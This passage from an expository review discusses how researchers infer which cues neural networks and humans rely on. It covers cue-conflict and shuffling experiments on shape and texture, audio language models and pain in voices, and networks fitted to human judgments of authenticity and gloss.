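Fine shuffling reduced accuracy the most for both people and networks, including the standard ResNet-50, for which the cue-conflict experiment might lead us to expect the reverse pattern. The standard ResNet-50 lost more accuracy than people did in every condition. Modern training made the same architecture much less dependent on local shape, and CLIP came close to the human figures. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial photographs depended more on texture.

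These figures don't show whether the standard network relies more on local shape or texture, because the alterations weren't equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, smoothing left about half the texture, while fine shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape.

#### Matching the damage

Jiang and colleagues estimated the damage from how much each alteration blurs the boundaries between categories. They described every image by a fixed set of features unrelated to the networks under test, and calculated the separability

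J = spread between category averages / spread within categories

The semantic degradation index of an alteration is then

SDI = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

An alteration that halves the separability has an index of 0.5. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy to blurring than to distorted shape at similar values of this index.

The index also has a weakness. Jiang and colleagues used the same 800 images to learn how to separate the 16 categories and to measure the original separability, using up to 512 combinations of features. Even 512 columns of random numbers would explain about 64% of the variance in the category labels of 800 images. Part of the original separability is therefore probably accidental, and an alteration could destroy that part without removing anything a network could use.

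Blurring doesn't isolate the effect of texture either. At the setting for which Jiang and colleagues report detailed measurements, it reduced one measure of contour preservation to 57% of its original value, so the drop in accuracy after blurring may come partly from lost contours.

### Which cue wins and which cue recognition needs

Conflict and suppression experiments can give different results without either being wrong. Jiang and colleagues distinguish preference, which is the cue that determines the decision when cues conflict, from reliance in ordinary recognition, which is how much accuracy depends on each cue when they agree. This kind of reliance differs from reliance as defined for a single changed cue because it also depends on whether the remaining cues can compensate.

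The two-cue example shows how much the measures can differ. Rule A, which copies cue 1, and the rule with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 both follow cue 1 for the inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1). In a conflict experiment with cues of equal strength, both would therefore have a 100% bias towards cue 1. If an experimenter instead uses natural inputs and fixes cue 1 at its average of 0, rule A always gives 0, so its output no longer separates "yes" from "no". The 0.6/0.4 rule changes its answer for only 12% of inputs, because cue 2 usually favours the same answer as cue 1. Fixing cue 2 instead has no effect on rule A and changes 8% of the 0.6/0.4 rule's answers.

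People show a similar difference. They gave the shape answer in about 96% of decisions about images whose shape and texture conflicted, but they lost only about 3% of their accuracy when ordinary photographs were coarsely shuffled. They could usually recognise an object without its overall outline when parts of the object, texture and colour all remained.

Despite the criticisms, Geirhos and colleagues showed that people and the four networks responded very differently to the same images. The size of the difference is uncertain, but unequal cue strength can't fully explain it, since both saw the same mixtures. The change from 22% to 81% after retraining is also hard to dismiss, because the test images and the architecture stayed the same. But the experiment doesn't show that networks need texture to recognise ordinary photographs, or that they ignore shape.

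Some of the remaining disagreement is about terminology. Geirhos and colleagues count a pattern of many small bottles as a texture, although each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would treat the contours in that pattern as local shape. Both sets of results fit the view that standard convolutional networks depend heavily on small-scale structure. Whether to call that structure texture or local shape depends partly on the definition and on the operation used to remove it.

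### Cues that a network encodes, discriminates or uses

A network that doesn't use a cue may lack the information, or it may have it but not apply it to the task. Li, Dong and Vesal (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?*, tried to tell which was the case for audio language models, which take speech as input and answer in text. They used recordings of 51 people who had put a hand in ice-cold or warm water and rated their pain. In some recordings, the speakers read sentences unrelated to pain, so only their voices could reveal it. In others, they said their rating aloud.

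The researchers asked seven models whether each speaker was in pain. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on speakers in pain and its accuracy on speakers not in pain, so guessing gives 50%. When the speakers stated their ratings, the models scored between 89% and 99.7%. When only the voice could reveal pain, every model scored between 48% and 50.2%.

The recordings and at least one model contained information about pain. A probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity, detected pain from an early layer of Qwen2.5-Omni. Its balanced accuracy was 74.1% for speakers who were not in its training data. Accuracy for pain fell in deeper layers, while information from spoken ratings became easier to extract.

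The researchers then tested whether the models could detect differences in the acoustic cues related to pain. They took one recording, shifted a cue up in one copy and down in another, and asked which copy had, for example, the higher pitch. Three people got 98.7% of these comparisons right. The table gives results for four of the models, and guessing would give 50% in every column. Spectral tilt is the balance between low and high frequencies.

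| Model | Pitch | Loudness | Spectral tilt | Pain from the voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 96 | 93 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92 | 90 | 91 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 83 | 95 | 91 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 60 | 52 | 44 | 49.8 |

Qwen2.5-Omni encoded information about pitch even in its final layers, but couldn't reliably identify the higher-pitched copy. The other three models could discriminate pitch, loudness and spectral tilt, but did no better than chance when asked about pain. So a model can encode a cue without being able to use it in an answer, and being able to use the cue for one question doesn't necessarily improve its answers to another.

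Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better when the prompt listed the measured cues as numbers. When it had to choose which of two clips by the same speaker expressed more pain, its score rose from 52.4% to 82.2%. With the numbers but no audio, it reached 89.4%. The model could evidently connect the cues with pain when it received them as text.

Li and colleagues conclude that the stronger models fail partly in reasoning about sound rather than in perceiving it. This is plausible, but the discrimination test used deliberately exaggerated differences. Pain may change a voice by much less, and the models could learn from the numbers in the prompt about small differences they couldn't detect in the audio. Asking them to compare pitch and loudness in the original pairs of clips would test whether they can hear those differences.

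Chance accuracy also doesn't prove that a model ignores the voice. GPT-realtime answered "pain" for 85% of the painless clips when it received the audio, but for only 6.3% when it received a transcript. The audio changed its answers without making them more accurate. To find out whether pitch influences the answers, an experimenter would have to shift a clip's pitch and see whether the answer changes.

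A probe measures how much information a layer contains, just as R² measures the information in a cue. It can't show that the model relies on that information, because the probe learns its own rule for extracting it. A discrimination task does require the model to respond to the cue, but only for the question the experimenter asked. A language model's reliance on a cue can change with every new prompt.

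### Do artificial stimuli test the natural rule?

Noise, hybrid animals and shuffled photographs are off-distribution inputs. They may mislead an experimenter about how a network treats natural inputs, as the independent variants did in the LIME example.

One way to check a rule inferred from artificial stimuli is to test whether it predicts decisions about natural ones. Classification images largely fail this test, since the digit templates misclassified most real digits. Shape bias doesn't consistently predict performance on ordinary photographs either. Kim and colleagues found that among ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways, those with a lower shape bias tended to be more accurate on ImageNet, but among different architectures, those with a higher shape bias did better.

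Comparing people and networks on the same images is unfair if the images are more familiar to one of them. Modern training often includes photographs with missing or altered patches, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this may have prepared some networks for their shuffled images. ResNet-50's gain from 28% to 62% may therefore partly reflect training on such photographs rather than a change in how the network recognises intact ones.

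The pitch experiments are the best evidence that artificial stimuli can work. Saddler and colleagues trained their networks only on natural sounds and tested them on synthetic tones that no instrument or voice would produce. The networks' responses matched human results in five separate experiments, which would be unlikely if they responded arbitrarily to unfamiliar tones. The result may not carry over to photographs, because a short tone has far fewer properties that an experimenter could change by accident.

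Smaller conflicts between cues reduce the problem, as they do with people. They don't require extra trials with most networks, because the scores contain no noise. The experimenter can start from a natural input, change one cue slightly and measure the effect directly. Changing one cue alone is easy for the loudness of a sound or the frequency of a harmonic, but much harder for texture, because every operation that altered texture in the studies above also altered contours to some extent.

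## Inferring human cues from networks fitted to human judgments

Few people can say exactly what makes a photograph look real or a vase look shiny, so an experimenter may not know which cues to vary. Some researchers use a network to look for them:

1. Collect human judgments of many images.
2. Train a network to predict the judgments, and test it on new images.
3. Find out which cues the network relies on.
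4. Conclude that people rely on the same cues.

A network can pass the test in step 2 while using the wrong cue. Suppose people's ratings follow rule A, which copies cue 1, plus random noise. The noise ceiling is the correlation that a perfect model of the underlying rule would have with the noisy ratings. The table shows how close three networks would come to that ceiling.

| Network's rule | Share of noise ceiling, cues correlated at 0.8 | Share of noise ceiling, cues uncorrelated | Change in output when cue 2 rises by 1 |
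|---|---|---|---|
| Copies cue 1 (rule A) | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Averages the cues (rule B) | 95% | 71% | 0.5 |
| Copies cue 2 | 80% | 0% | 1 |

With unlimited data and equal access to both cues, training would favour rule A. But a network has to extract the cues from pixels, and it may extract cue 2 more easily or not represent cue 1 at all.

Step 3 can fail because attribution methods may credit a cue the network doesn't use or miss one it does. Step 4 can fail even if step 3 succeeds, because a perfect description of the network that copies cue 2 would still be wrong about people.

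### Predicting how real an image looks

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, tested this approach on judgments of image authenticity. They started with 2,400 AI-generated images that 25 people had rated for authenticity (how natural the image looked), quality and match to the prompt. They removed 1,033 images whose prompts asked for unrealistic content, such as illustrations, leaving 1,367.

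They started with six vision networks that other researchers had already trained and froze them, leaving their weights unchanged. To each they added a regression head, a smaller network that turns the frozen network's features into a predicted rating. They trained each head ten times, with different random starting weights and different divisions of the images into training and test sets. Each head had roughly 500,000 to a million weights and was trained on about 950 images.

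To estimate the noise ceiling, Re Depaolini and Hasson repeatedly split the raters into groups of 12 and 13 and correlated the groups' average ratings. The correlation for authenticity was 0.50. An average over all 25 raters is less noisy, and the Spearman–Brown formula estimates its reliability:

2 × 0.50 / (1 + 0.50) = 0.67

The noise ceiling is the square root of the reliability, or 0.82.

The best networks had correlations of 0.62 and 0.63 with the ratings, nearly 80% of the ceiling. A correlation of 0.63 explains 40% of the variance in the ratings. Since 67% of the variance isn't noise, about two-fifths of the predictable variance remains unexplained. A network that used the wrong cue in the two-cue example would do just as well.

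### Authenticity or quality?

Average authenticity and average quality ratings had a correlation of 0.84. A network could therefore predict authenticity fairly well from the wrong cue, quality, by detecting blur and other technical flaws.

Re Depaolini and Hasson tested for this with a partial correlation. It removes from both the authenticity ratings A and the predictions P whatever a straight line can predict from the quality ratings Q, then correlates what remains:

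r(A,P|Q) = [r(A,P) − r(A,Q)·r(P,Q)] / √[(1 − r(A,Q)²)·(1 − r(P,Q)²)]

For Barlow Twins, a network originally trained without labels, the average correlations give

(0.62 − 0.84 × 0.60) / √(0.29 × 0.64) ≈ 0.27

The partial correlation that the researchers report, an average over the ten retrainings, is 0.24.

| Network | Correlation with authenticity | Correlation with quality | Partial correlation |
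|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| VGG-19 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

The two VGG networks predicted authenticity better than EfficientNetB3 did, but almost entirely through what authenticity has in common with quality. Someone choosing a model of human judgment by accuracy alone would have preferred the VGG networks.

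The partial correlations are less conclusive than they look, because quality ratings are also noisy, with a reliability of 0.76. Controlling for a noisy measure of a cue removes only part of the cue's effect. Suppose true authenticity and true quality correlate at 0.8, and a network responds only to true quality. If the errors in the two ratings were independent, that network would still have a partial correlation of 0.39 with authenticity, higher than any in the table.

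But the errors probably weren't independent. If they had been, the correlation between the two average ratings could not have exceeded √(0.67 × 0.76) = 0.71, but it was 0.84. The same people gave both ratings, so someone who liked an image may have rated it higher on both scales. Shared errors lower the partial correlation. At the observed 0.84, the same quality-only network would have a partial correlation of −0.29, so the test can err in either direction.

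A simpler comparison supports the conclusion about the VGG networks. Their heads learned from authenticity ratings but predicted quality ratings better. The greater consistency of people's quality ratings doesn't fully explain this, because VGG-19 also came closer to the noise ceiling for quality (72%) than for authenticity (68%).

### Stable maps that disagree

To find out which parts of an image each network relied on, Re Depaolini and Hasson used three methods to make heatmaps:

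- Grad-CAM weights each feature map in a late layer by the average slope of the output with respect to it, adds the maps up, and enlarges the result to the size of the image.
- Masking covers squares of 3, 17 and 65 pixels around every pixel and records how much the predicted rating falls.
- LIME fits its local regression to versions of the image with random patches hidden.

The maps were usually stable when the researchers retrained the same kind of network. The average correlation between Grad-CAM maps from different retrainings was 0.99 for four of the networks, 0.85 for EfficientNetB3 and 0.78 for DenseNet161. For LIME, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.88. However, the ten retrainings changed only the heads and kept the features frozen, so training whole networks from scratch might give less stable maps.

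Different networks generally produced different maps for the same image. Grad-CAM maps agreed moderately at best, and those of the VGG networks differed from the rest. Masking maps had an average correlation close to zero between networks, except for the two VGG networks, whose maps correlated at 0.35. LIME maps also agreed only weakly. Re Depaolini and Hasson call this a Rashomon effect, in which models with similar accuracy have different explanations. They conclude that a heatmap from a single successful network is weak evidence about the cues people use.

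The conclusion is sound, but the disagreement doesn't prove that the networks rely on different cues. If an image is equally sharp everywhere, one network might estimate sharpness from the face and another from the background, so their maps would differ although the cue was the same. Matching maps wouldn't prove that the cue was the same either, since one network might respond to the sharpness of a hand and another to its six fingers. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, makes the same distinction between which regions a model uses and what it detects in them.

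The methods may also cause some of the disagreement. LIME's regressions explained only about 44% to 60% of the variance in the networks' outputs, and the masking maps assign a separate value to every pixel, with little smoothing.

The evidence that the networks really differ is stronger for their predictions. When Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the predictions of all 60 trained models, the correlation with human ratings rose to 0.73, compared with 0.64 for the best single type of network in that experiment. Averaging away the random differences between retrainings of that network would raise its correlation only to about 0.67, so most of the gain must come from combining networks that capture different information. However, the combined model does not show which of that information people use.

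### Gloss judgments from a single filter

In *Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks*, Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest network that could predict human gloss judgments. They rendered 3,888 images by combining 36 shapes, 36 lighting environments and three viewpoints, and gave each object a random degree of shininess. In an online experiment, 295 people adjusted a reference object until it looked as glossy as the one in the image. At least three people judged each image.

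People agreed with one another about gloss but were often wrong. The median correlation between one person's settings and the average of the others' was 0.86, while the average settings had a correlation of only 0.52 with the objects' physical reflectance. Researchers can use these shared errors to distinguish a network that reproduces human gloss judgments from one that measures reflectance. A large network trained on physical reflectance with many additional images reached a correlation of about 0.9 with the true values, but less than 0.5 with human judgments.

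The smallest network trained on human judgments has one kernel, a filter that covers 15 by 15 pixels in three colour channels. The network slides the kernel across the image, takes the strongest response and adds a constant to predict gloss. It has 675 kernel weights, compared with at least half a million in each authenticity head. The network's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with human judgments on shapes or lighting environments left out of training. Networks with three layers and 64 kernels per layer predicted the average judgment about as well as an individual person's settings did.

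Morimoto and colleagues describe 0.65 as 75% of the ceiling, but their ceiling is the agreement between one person and the others. The noise ceiling for an average of three people would be higher, roughly 0.97, and the single kernel's 0.65 is about two-thirds of that. The percentages from the gloss and authenticity studies are therefore not directly comparable.

#### Looking at the kernel

Because the network has only one kernel, the researchers can look at its weights directly and don't need a heatmap. They trained the network 24 times, each time leaving out three shapes or three lighting environments. All 24 kernels had a bright blob with a darker surround, crossed by one or two diagonal ridges. This pattern responds strongly to highlights, especially elongated ones. The similarity between the kernels is partly to be expected, because any two training sets shared at least 90% of their images.

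The kernels were also yellowish in the bright part and bluish around it, like sunlit highlights against parts lit by the sky. To investigate this, Morimoto and colleagues rendered the images again with the colours of the lighting shifted by a quarter of the colour circle. They trained a new network on these images using the original human judgments, assuming that the judgments would stay the same. The colours in the new network's kernel shifted by about the same amount as the lighting.

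The kernel's colours therefore reflect the lighting in the training images and are not evidence that people use colour to judge gloss. Even if people relied on brightness alone, a network fitted to their judgments could use colour, because colour is correlated with brightness in highlights. The ridges are better evidence about people, because they did not appear in single-kernel networks trained on physical reflectance.

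#### Tests on new images

Morimoto and colleagues tested the networks on three further sets of images. For the first, they rotated, shifted, blurred or weakened the highlights in their own images. These changes generally lowered the predicted gloss, as earlier experiments had found with people, but rotation raised the prediction for 790 of the 3,888 images.

The other two sets came from earlier studies and already had human judgments:

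| Test | Single kernel | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 42,120 rendered images, average correlation by lighting | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 42,120 rendered images, average correlation by shape | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 185 photographs, correctly sorted as glossy or matte | 91.9% | 71.9% |

For each network, the researchers chose the boundary between glossy and matte that gave the best accuracy on these photographs, so both percentages are somewhat inflated. The difference between them is still striking. The larger network was better at predicting judgments of the original kind of image, but it had probably learned patterns that don't hold in photographs.

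### Does a small network leave fewer rival explanations?

An analyst can read a small network's computation directly, so the third step of the inference doesn't depend on the choice of attribution method. The authenticity study shows how much that choice can matter. A network with few parameters also can't fit as many accidental patterns, which may explain the success with photographs.

The fourth step is still uncertain, because a network too small to compute the cue that people use can at best find a correlated substitute. In the two-cue example, a network given only cue 2 is easy to understand, but cue 2 is not what people use. A single kernel can't compare the shape of a whole object with the position of its highlights. If people make that comparison, the kernel's blob and ridges may be a local substitute for it.

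Morimoto and colleagues see their kernels as a way to identify useful information in the image, and warn against concluding that human vision contains gloss detectors like them. Wichmann and Geirhos argue that a model is easier to understand when it has few parameters and its parts have identifiable functions. They add that complex behaviour may not have a simple model that also predicts it well.

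Researchers can rule out some rival explanations by changing only one property of a network. In 2021, Storrs and colleagues found that a generative network, which learns the structure of images without labels, predicted human gloss judgments better than a network trained to classify images. The two networks also had different architectures, so this result alone does not show that generative learning explains human gloss perception.

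Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, repeated the comparison using networks with the same architecture. They varied only the weight α given to generative learning, from 0 (pure classification) to 1 (purely generative). This time, pure classification matched human gloss judgments better than purely generative learning did, and an equal mixture matched them best. The earlier result had probably mixed up the effects of training and architecture, just as a regression can mix up the effects of two correlated cues.

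### Comparing networks with maps made by people

Researchers have also asked people to mark the parts of an image that matter for recognizing an object, so they can compare those parts with a network's heatmap. In an online game called Clicktionary, one player selects parts of a photograph and a partner tries to name the object from those parts as quickly as possible. A larger version called ClickMe replaces the partner with a VGG-16 network. The resulting map for each image shows how often players selected each pixel.

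In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared these maps, which covered 196,499 photographs in ClickMe and 200 in Clicktionary, with gradient-based heatmaps from 84 networks. Two random halves of the ClickMe players produced maps with an average correlation of 0.66, so the researchers divided each network's correlation with the human maps by 0.66 to get its score. The best score was 38%. Among networks more accurate than that one, scores tended to fall as accuracy rose. The most accurate network, which classified 85.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly, scored 22%.

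Players tend to select the centre of the image, and a control that used the same average human map for every photograph scored at least as well as half of the networks. A score of 20% or 30% may therefore reflect little more than objects usually being near the centre.

The human maps are also limited, because they record what players thought would help a partner, which may not be what the players rely on themselves. In ClickMe, the partner was a network, so players may have learned which parts of an image helped that network.

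Fel and colleagues also trained networks to match the human maps while learning to classify. This raised one network's score from 28.7% to 72.6% and its accuracy by 4%. Accuracy and human-like maps are therefore compatible, and the trade-off was a property of the networks that engineers had happened to build. However, a high score is weaker evidence when a network has been trained to achieve it.

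Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found the same decline with more recent networks. Agreement with human maps was highest for a network trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to images, and much lower for more accurate networks. They suggest that the more accurate networks exploit features such as background textures. But training a network to resist misleading changes may make its gradients smoother, and so more like a map of clicks, even if the cues it relies on stay the same.

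In a 2026 experiment, Chang Ortega and colleagues found that training alone can change the agreement. With the architecture fixed, the networks' heatmaps were most like the ClickMe maps at α = 0.3, but their mistakes on distorted photographs were most like people's at α values of about 0.5 to 0.6.

### Agreement in predictions, maps and responses to change

A network that predicts human judgments well uses information correlated with those judgments. Better predictions rule out some alternative accounts of which cues people use, but slowly, because the cues are correlated. Errors that the network shares with people narrow the possibilities faster, as in the gloss judgments.

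If a network's heatmap also matches a human map, the network and people probably draw on the same parts of the image. Comparing the maps can expose a network that relies on the background when people rely on the object. It can't distinguish between cues in the same place, such as the shape and texture of an animal's head. Authenticity judgments have no established human map to compare with. Re Depaolini and Hasson point out that asking people to mark the authentic parts of an image assumes that authenticity has a location.

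Stronger evidence comes from changing one cue and comparing how people and the network respond. If both change their judgments by similar amounts, both rely on that cue, at least within the range tested. They may still compute their judgments differently, and the evidence is weaker if other cues changed too.

In an experiment of this kind, Fel and colleagues showed 199 people and the networks photographs with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible, and asked whether each contained an animal. One network trained on the ClickMe maps matched the human pattern of accuracy more closely than its counterpart trained without them, although its training hadn't included this task. The experiment varied how much of the important area was visible, so it didn't separate the cues within that area.

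The most informative changes are those for which rival networks predict different responses. For authenticity, an experimenter could slightly blur a believable photograph, or add an impossible shadow to a sharp one. If the VGG networks track only quality, their predicted ratings should fall for the blurred photograph but hardly change for the one with the impossible shadow. The experimenter could then check whether people's ratings change in the same way. For gloss, the experimenter could show people the 790 images in which rotating the highlights raised the predicted gloss. If most of those objects looked less glossy to people after the rotation, people must be using something that the network misses.
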